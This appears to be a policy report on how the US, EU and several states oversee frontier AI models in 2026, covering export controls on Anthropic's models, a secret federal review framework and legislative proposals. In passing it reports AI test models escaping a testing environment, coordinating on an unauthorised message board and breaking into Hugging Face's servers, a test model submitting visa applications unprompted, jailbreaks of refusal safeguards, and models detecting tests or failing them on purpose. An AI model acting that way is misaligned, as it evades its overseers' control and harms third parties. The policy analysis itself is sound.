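No US statute requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier AI model. But since June 2026, the federal government has decided when customers could use at least three such models, through private requests and an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union and a few American states have passed statutes on frontier AI, but these let developers write much of the standard they must meet.

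### Voluntary testing and Mythos

The oldest federal arrangement is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI can't force a company to take part or to delay a release, so companies don't need a way to appeal.

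CAISI published some of its findings, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, news reports claimed that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it continue, arguing that published findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models (Budd, 2026). The findings would also have given companies some idea of what federal testers look for.

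By then officials were worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital or bank could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to break in. Around the end of April, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for overseeing new models. Some officials reportedly wanted to see each model first but not to block its release.

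### Executive Order 14409

The first draft of the president's order went further, proposing a mandatory 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web. President Trump called off the signing on May 21 because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once officials cut the review to 30 days.

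Trump signed the shorter version on June 2. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on the president's general powers and names no statute that authorises the review. It has three main provisions on new models:

- Agencies must develop a classified benchmark for how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
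- Agencies must design a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.
- Nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports often say. If a company wanted its partners to have a model on September 1 and the public to have it two weeks later, the government could have it from August 2, about six weeks before the public. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so that period could take up much of the time between releases.

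The promise not to create a licence applies only to that section of the order, and another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have. The Commerce Department could therefore, at least in theory, restrict a model under export law without breaking the promise. A company can't sue to enforce the order, because Trump included a standard clause saying the order creates no enforceable rights.

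The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the company still disagree about a model's safety. The order doesn't settle this. In principle the company can go ahead, but it would have to consider what the government might do next. The Brennan Center also doubts that the government has enough experts. Among the agencies in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has less experience with AI.

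### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models without relying on a voluntary framework. Its June 12 directive barred all foreigners, "whether inside or outside the United States", from Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had 90 minutes to act, according to the non-profit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records.

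A weakness in the models' safeguards prompted the directive. Fable was supposed to refuse certain requests to find software flaws, but *Fable's return and fallout* recounts that researchers at Amazon had found a way around this. The government hadn't yet had time to develop its classified benchmark, so it acted on a competitor's discovery instead of its own test. It cited national security but, as Just Security notes, did not publish the directive. Anthropic could have asked the department to reconsider or made a narrow claim in court, but it chose to negotiate. The legality of controlling a model this way is still undecided.

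On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Government agencies had approved its members. Protect Democracy complains that nobody outside knows who they were or how the agencies chose them, so a hospital that wanted Mythos to check its systems couldn't tell why it had been left out. Commerce's spokesman said only that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

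Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department dropped the licence requirement in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic also added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had found. Within days, some users complained that Fable performed worse than before.

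The outcome resembles a settlement, but other companies learned less from it than brokers learned from the SEC's detailed order against Knight Capital. An AI company can infer from Fable that the government may act if somebody gets around a model's safeguards against hacking. But people get around most models' safeguards, and the company can't tell how serious a weakness has to be before the government acts or which repairs would be enough.

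### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the same day that the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would start GPT-5.6 with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It had already shown the government its release plans and what the model could do, and had shared the partners' participation with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the model came out the next day, 13 days after the preview.

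The government cited no legal authority for this request and published no reasons. OpenAI had agreed to the request, so it had no order to appeal. This is a fairly pure case of de facto licensing, since the company waited for official approval that no law required.

OpenAI may have agreed partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner argues this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treating the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model. The timing is consistent with his argument, although OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to keep the government happy, including its Pentagon contracts. Google soon gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model too.

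The government compelled Anthropic but only asked OpenAI, which raises the question of whether it treats similar cases the same way. The Brennan Center wonders whether Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon played a part, though the administration's allies deny it. One important difference is that Fable was already on sale with a known weakness, while GPT-5.6 hadn't been released. It would be fairer to compare Fable with another model already on sale with a similar weakness, but outsiders would need to know how serious each weakness was.

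### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but didn't let anyone copy or photograph it, so some of the companies that might use the framework had to work from memory.

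People familiar with these discussions described several of its terms to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither of these conditions clearly.
- It excludes open-weight models and restricts nothing about them after release.
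- The review comes with security terms: limits on employees' access to the model, storage in a high-security environment, and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes sense because a test of an early version may not reveal much about the finished product. But testing later leaves the company less time to fix a serious fault before the planned release.

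Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported beforehand that officials were expected to model the framework on the reviews they were already doing. If they did, they turned a few weeks of case-by-case practice into written policy, much as agencies do when they issue guidance. But most of the industry can't read the framework. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, a firm that wasn't briefed may decide not to volunteer because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to.

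Excluding open models is hard to justify by risk alone. When officials worried about Fable, Anthropic could switch it off and add safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights can do neither, so the case for checking an open model before release is stronger. The administration may have wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, which a voluntary American scheme couldn't control anyway. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) mentions that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and a supporter of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The meeting is a reason to ask about his influence, but it doesn't show that he caused the exclusion.

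### What the framework leaves out

A review before release would probably have missed a serious security incident this summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI was still testing the models, so it might not yet have submitted them for review.

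OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day the outside investigators published theirs. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's secrecy. The contrast is fair, but OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, and another company might not. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). NHTSA could order companies to report crashes of automated cars because a statute let it demand information, but Congress has given no agency an equivalent power designed for frontier AI.

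### Why keep it secret?

The administration has explained very little. The official who announced the framework acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons.

Officials can reasonably argue for keeping the tests themselves secret. If they published a fixed set of hacking problems, a company could train its model to fail them on purpose or to refuse only those requests. NHTSA had a similar fear about a fixed driving test. A list of the attacks that most concern the NSA might also help attackers. Officials who have reviewed only a few models may also want to change their methods quickly, without first rewriting a public document.

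None of this explains why a company can't find out who decides, how long the review can take or how to dispute a result. Protect Democracy asked four agencies for this kind of information in August and said it didn't want classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued in September and soon reached an agreement with the government. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests officials could keep their tests classified and publish a simpler measure, based on computing power or capability, so developers would at least know whether a model needs review.

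Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. Congress can't compare the framework's results with those of another policy, and researchers can't point out that a test measures the wrong thing. The participating companies can point out such flaws, but they benefit from easier tests.

### Critics from both parties

Groups that seldom agree about regulation have united in objecting to the secrecy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which supports stronger rules for AI, helped organise a letter to Trump from 28 organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some details, but argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

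The worry about capture is reasonable, because the three labs that commented on the draft were the most likely to face review, and smaller competitors had no chance to object. But the review excludes open models, so a small company that publishes its weights avoids the delay, even if it dislikes being left out of the meetings. Small developers of closed models may be hurt most, because they could need the government's approval without knowing its terms.

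Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks this "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" will be more arbitrary and more burdensome for developers than the Biden administration's approach. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a different complaint from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to govern such an important technology. His point is that nobody can rely on such rules.

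Conner is more worried about favouritism. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the executive order, the export controls and the limited release together do. In his example, a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, which would give one party better AI before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't detect it if it had, because the government hasn't published its list of trusted partners or how it chooses them.

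Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on releases, with disclosure and judicial review. In October, Conner (2026) also asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, might have to wait until the American review ended before testing new models.

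Dean Ball's criticism has attracted attention because he worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025. He has since moved to OpenAI, which has a direct interest in how the government reviews its models. In a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball argues that the courts will have to settle the dispute over the June controls, and that it should matter legally that the technology is a large *language* model. He doesn't think this would rule out all regulation; he would rather regulate the leading labs as organisations than license each model. He co-wrote a paper on that idea before joining the government (Ball, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation also recommended in May that reviews focus on developers, since a system's abilities depend on the model and on the tools and computing power around it.

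### The EU's AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The measure is crude because a more efficient company may train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. But a developer can work out before training starts whether its model will cross this threshold, which it can't do with the NSA's classified one.

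A company with such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are open-ended because the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with companies, researchers and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

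Under the code, each company writes a safety framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The company has to decide in advance how much risk it would accept, test the model against that limit, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office. It doesn't need permission to release the model. Two companies could set different limits for the same danger, and the AI Office would have to decide whether both were good enough. It will probably develop a standard by comparing the reports, as the FDA does with applications. The public may see only summaries, so outsiders could find this standard hard to follow.

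Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, at almost the same time as the White House finished its framework. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

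The definition of a serious incident shows how much is left to practice even when lawmakers write a definition. The Act lists the results that count:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify is debatable. Nobody died, and a lawyer for the company could argue that reading files on someone else's server doesn't seriously harm property. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when the attack happened. The code of practice, though, treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable and gives companies five days to make a first report. A regulator who waited for irreversible damage would overlook the near misses that Sabel and Simon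 think organisations learn most from. But a very broad definition might overwhelm the AI Office with reports of minor faults, and the Commission has had few cases so far in which to settle the question.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

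The state mainly holds a company to its own promises, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't approve the framework or decide how safe a model must be, so officials don't have to write a technical test that might be out of date within a year. Researchers and journalists can also compare companies' frameworks, which outsiders can't do with the federal one. But a company that promises to delay a risky model faces more legal risk than one that promises only to "consider" a delay. Developers may therefore write vaguer frameworks, just as an agency has reason to promise less in its guidance.

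California also requires reports of critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve actual injury or a catastrophe. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases catastrophic risk. Axios reports that the state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face, and these conditions help explain why.

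New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. The law is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, and it may develop more expertise than California's emergency agency, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes. Illinois has also passed a law that relies on developers' own safety frameworks.

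The federal government may still override these laws. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, notes that Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025 and urged Congress the following March to set a uniform national standard. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the state laws will probably remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

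| System | Who sets the criteria | Who sees the decisions | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | CAISI, under agreements with developers | The developer and officials, though CAISI has published some evaluations | No appeal needed, since CAISI can't block a release |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | The company, and the public only if someone discloses them | The company, but on narrow grounds in court |
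| US voluntary framework | The NSA's director sets the threshold, and several agencies review models | The developer and officials | Nobody, under the executive order |
| EU AI Act | Lawmakers set the duties, and developers propose risk limits that the AI Office can question | The developer and the AI Office, with some public summaries | The developer, in the EU's courts |
| California's law | Lawmakers choose the topics, and each developer writes its own framework | Everyone can read the frameworks and model summaries, but not individual incident reports | The developer can defend itself in court if the state sues |
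| New York's law, from 2027 | Much as in California, with a new state office | Everyone can read the frameworks, and the state receives incident reports | The developer can defend itself in court if the state sues |

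## What do the earlier cases predict for frontier AI?

The histories of medical software, algorithmic trading and automated driving suggest five predictions about how the US government will oversee frontier AI. The federal decisions available to check them cover only about six months, and most involve just two companies. A prediction that fits the 2026 record could therefore still easily be wrong.

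### Informal practice lasts until an accident or a statute ends it

The SEC inspected exchanges' systems under a largely voluntary programme for more than 20 years, until Knight Capital's losses helped persuade it to make a rule. Drug regulation followed a similar path. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, describes how an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937 without testing whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time, but passed one only in 1938, after these deaths. The law gave the FDA just 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

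But agencies sometimes end an informal practice on their own. The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule months before the flash crash, and the FDA withdrew its draft software policy in 2005 without an accident or a new law to force it. Accidents don't always lead to rules. The FDA wrote that draft policy while it was dealing with the Therac-25 overdoses.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 might have ended the government's informal approach, but the government responded with more informal measures. In September, Trump signed an accord with AI companies that he has called "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In October, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Congress was also slow. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared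 committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were also negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The prediction therefore holds so far, but six months is short compared with the 18 years before the FDA withdrew its first draft policy on software. The drug laws also suggest that a bill can matter even if it fails at first, because Congress may pass whatever text is ready when an accident happens.

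### Reporting duties come before performance standards

An agency can require accident reports without first deciding what counts as safe. NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars in 2021, and five years later it was only starting to gather data for a driving standard.

The order was different in the other two industries. The SEC required brokers to control their customers' orders almost a decade before brokers began reporting to its audit trail, and the FDA gets test results for many devices before they go on sale. The prediction fits best where an agency can't demand evidence before sale and there is no agreed test, which is roughly the case for frontier AI.

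The state laws follow this pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal task force has also started with reporting. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan reports. One of the task force's leaders is building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

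However, the Commerce Department had already restricted Fable in June, before any such system existed, which shows that a worried government may act on a product before it has a way to collect reports. Trump's June order called for a hacking benchmark but not incident reports. The benchmark measures what a model can do, not how well a company controls it, so it is not quite a safety standard.

Agencies will learn more from reports if companies have to include near misses. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June, an incident could be reportable without causing actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, a later House bill, would require reports within 72 hours instead of the draft's 15 days, and three of its four reporting triggers don't require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The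 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists these three as unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control.

### The first firm bears most of the uncertainty

Stern found that the first device in a new category spent 34% longer in review than the second. Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty, was the first broker to learn in detail what "reasonably designed" controls had to include.

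Going first has advantages too. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, supplied the evidence the FDA used to build a new category, and its competitors had to meet the resulting requirements. Knight also seems a rather weak example, since it suffered for its own carelessness as well as the rule's vagueness.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits the prediction fairly well. The controls on its models lasted 18 days, while OpenAI, which came second, only limited the release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days. But Fable already had a known weakness, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a suspicion that officials weren't seriously alarmed by the model and wanted to hurt the company. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer similarly said the administration's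 first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

The government's request to OpenAI is some evidence that Anthropic was the first case under a general policy, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats it that way. The request doesn't rule out a feud, because officials could have begun with a company they disliked and then found the power useful. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to know how long the government spent reviewing each later model and what it asked for. If uncertainty was the problem, reviews should get shorter as companies learn what officials want.

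The first firms have also had a chance to shape the system, because they commented on the draft voluntary framework. One company may therefore bear the burden of going first while others end up with the lasting disadvantage.

### Reviewing firms instead of products needs new legislation

The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot is the main evidence for this prediction, because the agency concluded that it would need a new law to assess companies instead of devices. But the SEC already regulates brokers as firms, so it could require risk controls without a new law. The prediction probably applies only where Congress wrote the existing statute around a product.

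Frontier AI has no such federal statute, and the administration has tried to review firms by agreement. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX set deadlines for promises they made in the September accord. Each is supposed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, minimum internal standards should follow, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

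The companies agreed to this without a new law, which is some evidence against the prediction. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Companies may comply anyway, since the government showed in June that it was willing to use export controls. It is too early to tell what officials would do if a company refused to fix a serious problem an auditor found, and their response would show whether they can oversee firms without a statute.

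### Policy swings with administrations

The FCC adopted and repealed its internet rules as the party in power changed, and the CFTC dropped its plan to inspect source code after an opponent of the plan became chairman. Policies that Congress wrote into law, such as the 510(k) route, have lasted longer. Some informal policies have also survived. The Trump administration shortened NHTSA's crash-reporting order but kept it, and the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 led to similar agreements with other companies in 2026.

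Federal policy on frontier AI has changed even within a single administration. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI and promised in June that his own order would not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress considers the requirements in Biden's order small compared with what the Trump administration has since assembled. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the change left some in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation.

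The prediction that informal policy would be unstable was right, but a change of president didn't cause this reversal. A new model that was unusually good at hacking seems to have mattered more. No one can know before 2029 whether the arrangement will survive the next change of president.

### How far does the analogy go?

Frontier models differ from the earlier technologies in ways that mostly make it harder for regulators to learn from cases. One difference is that few companies build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at five to ten, whereas the FDA authorised 86 AI devices in a single quarter. With so few companies, officials can get to know each one well, but they have few decisions to compare.

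A frontier model also has no fixed intended use. The FDA can compare two insulin apps because both recommend insulin doses, but people use the same language model to write essays, plan holidays and look for security flaws. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares general-purpose AI to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that run on it. She also points out that outsiders can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, whereas companies keep their most advanced models and methods secret. An AI agency would therefore depend much more on developers than NHTSA depends on carmakers, because NHTSA can buy a car and test it.

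Models also change quickly. By 2025, developers were updating their models' weights almost every week, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At that rate, a model could go through four versions during a 30-day review. Regulators could approve updates in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans, but a developer would struggle to list everything that might change when it retrains a general model.

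Some mistakes might also be irreversible. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash, and carmakers can recall faulty cars, but an AI company can't recall stolen model weights or undo the release of a biological weapon that its model helped someone make. Other harms may be hard to see. Exchanges record every order, but a model might help with a crime without anyone outside the company knowing, or subtly sabotage the software it writes.

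Secrecy is a different sort of problem because the government could correct it. When the FDA clears a device, it publishes at least a thin summary, from which the next company can infer something about the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* adds that a company can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. Secret decisions can still guide the officials who made them, at least until those officials leave, but a company that has never seen the decisions can't use them as precedent.

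### What can twenty safe releases prove?

An agency might look at a run of releases without a disaster and conclude that the risk is low. A short calculation shows how little such a record proves. Suppose that every release has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster and that the releases are independent. The chance that *n* releases all pass safely is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

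(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 releases, the bound is about 14%. For 1,357 releases, the number of AI medical devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted, it would be about 0.2%. Companies have recalled some of those devices, so the comparison shows only the effect of a larger record. Dividing 3 by the number of releases gives nearly the same bounds.

| Releases without a disaster | Upper bound on the risk per release |
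|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,357 | 0.2% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk might be one in a million, but 20 safe releases are too few to distinguish that from one in ten. Even a bound of 0.2% might not reassure anyone if the harm were large enough. If the risk per release were 0.2%, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 releases would be almost one in five.

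All three assumptions probably make the record look more informative than it is:

- **Independence:** If the 20 releases came from five families of models, and every model in a family shared the same flaws, the record would be closer to five cases than 20. The bound would rise to 45%.
- **Equal risk:** Newer models are usually more capable, so they may be more dangerous. If the first 19 releases had carried no risk at all, the twentieth could have had a 95% chance of causing a disaster, and there would still have been a 5% chance of a clean record.
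- **Full detection:** If people noticed only half of all disasters, the bound would double to 28%. This might seem impossible for a disaster, but a stolen model or a hidden flaw in important software could go unnoticed for years.

Regulators can learn more from testing because they don't have to wait for each release. They could put one model through 3,000 simulated attempts to escape from its controls. If it never succeeded, the same formula would give an upper bound of 0.1% on its chance of success per attempt. They could also change one safeguard at a time to see which one mattered, without hurting anyone.

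Near misses also help. Suppose five of 20 releases led to a serious breach, and studies of breaches suggested that about one in 50 would become a disaster. The estimated risk would be 5/20 × 1/50, or 0.5% per release. That estimate is far more useful than knowing only that the risk is probably below 14%, although the one-in-50 figure would itself be uncertain.

The main weakness of testing is that a model may behave differently in real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites evidence that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. If so, 3,000 successful tests may mostly show that the model can recognise a test. An agency would need to compare its results with records of ordinary use, which is another reason to require reports.

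### What would the main proposals teach an agency?

Of the proposals, a registry would require officials to know the least before they started. Under Hadfield's plan, developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large each advanced model was, what data they had used, what tests they had run and what they knew about its risks. They wouldn't have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access would have to check that the model was registered, so officials could halt much of its use by suspending the registration. If one developer reported a dangerous ability, officials could ask the others whether they had looked for it. But officials would learn only what developers had already found out.

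Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power. They think thresholds based on training computation go out of date too quickly. In September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed a bill with such a threshold, OpenAI released o1-mini. This small model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, but it beat many larger models at coding and maths. An agency that oversaw the whole company could also study the models the company used internally and its protection against sabotage by employees. This would have been useful at OpenAI in July, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The approach could miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. It also shares a problem with Pre-Cert, because a well-run company can still make a bad product.

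Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what these companies would have to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that lawmakers consider each safety practice (such as protecting model weights or reporting vulnerabilities) and decide how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. The paper recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn. The SEC did something like this with the Market Access Rule, whose general wording became clearer through the Knight order and later settlements. But the FDA's draft software policy shows that a provisional approach can stay provisional. The plan would work better if the agency had to publish its decisions and reconsider the principles on a fixed date.

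Governments could also leave much of the experimenting to private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) propose requiring AI companies to buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, and a regulator would lose its licence if it couldn't show that it achieved them. Ball's version is voluntary and protects companies that join from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

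Competition would let officials compare several methods at once, as Sabel and Simon recommend. They could soon see which regulator best prevented common harms such as fraud, but it would be harder to tell which best prevented rare disasters. Suppose one regulator's clients had a 1% risk of disaster per release and another's had 10%. After ten releases each, the first would have a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 35% chance. Officials would therefore have to judge the regulators by their tests and near misses. Meanwhile, companies might prefer whichever regulator was cheapest or most lenient.

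Staged approval could teach an agency the most, but officials would have to know more before they began. *Certified Safe* bases its plan on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft:

1. Before training a very large model, a developer gets permission by describing the model, its security and how it expects the model's abilities to develop.
2. During training, officials monitor progress and list what the developer must prove. The developer proposes an experiment for each requirement.
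3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and officials check the results. If the model passes, they set conditions for its release and for monitoring afterwards.

The forecast in the first step is particularly useful because if developers repeatedly underestimated what their models would be able to do, officials would discover this before release and could demand wider safety margins. But the plan needs a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them, and neither exists yet. Aviation also produces evidence much faster than frontier AI. American airlines make more than ten million flights a year, so a bad requirement is likely to show up in the record sooner than it would for a handful of models.

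Three bills in Congress combine parts of these ideas. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What a developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | To meet government safety standards |
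| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No approval, and no binding federal safety standard |

Officials would learn most directly from the SAFE AI Act, because their own staff would watch the tests and could examine models before companies used them internally. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers might release several new generations of models before then. The MONITOR Act would produce a formal decision on every covered model, and these decisions could form a body of precedent if the government published its reasons.

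The July version of the FRONTIER Act was more modest, but it dealt well with secrecy. Rep. Trahan's office says an emergency order against a model would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to get it lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the government made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. If these orders were published, the next company could learn much more from them than from the June directive against Anthropic.

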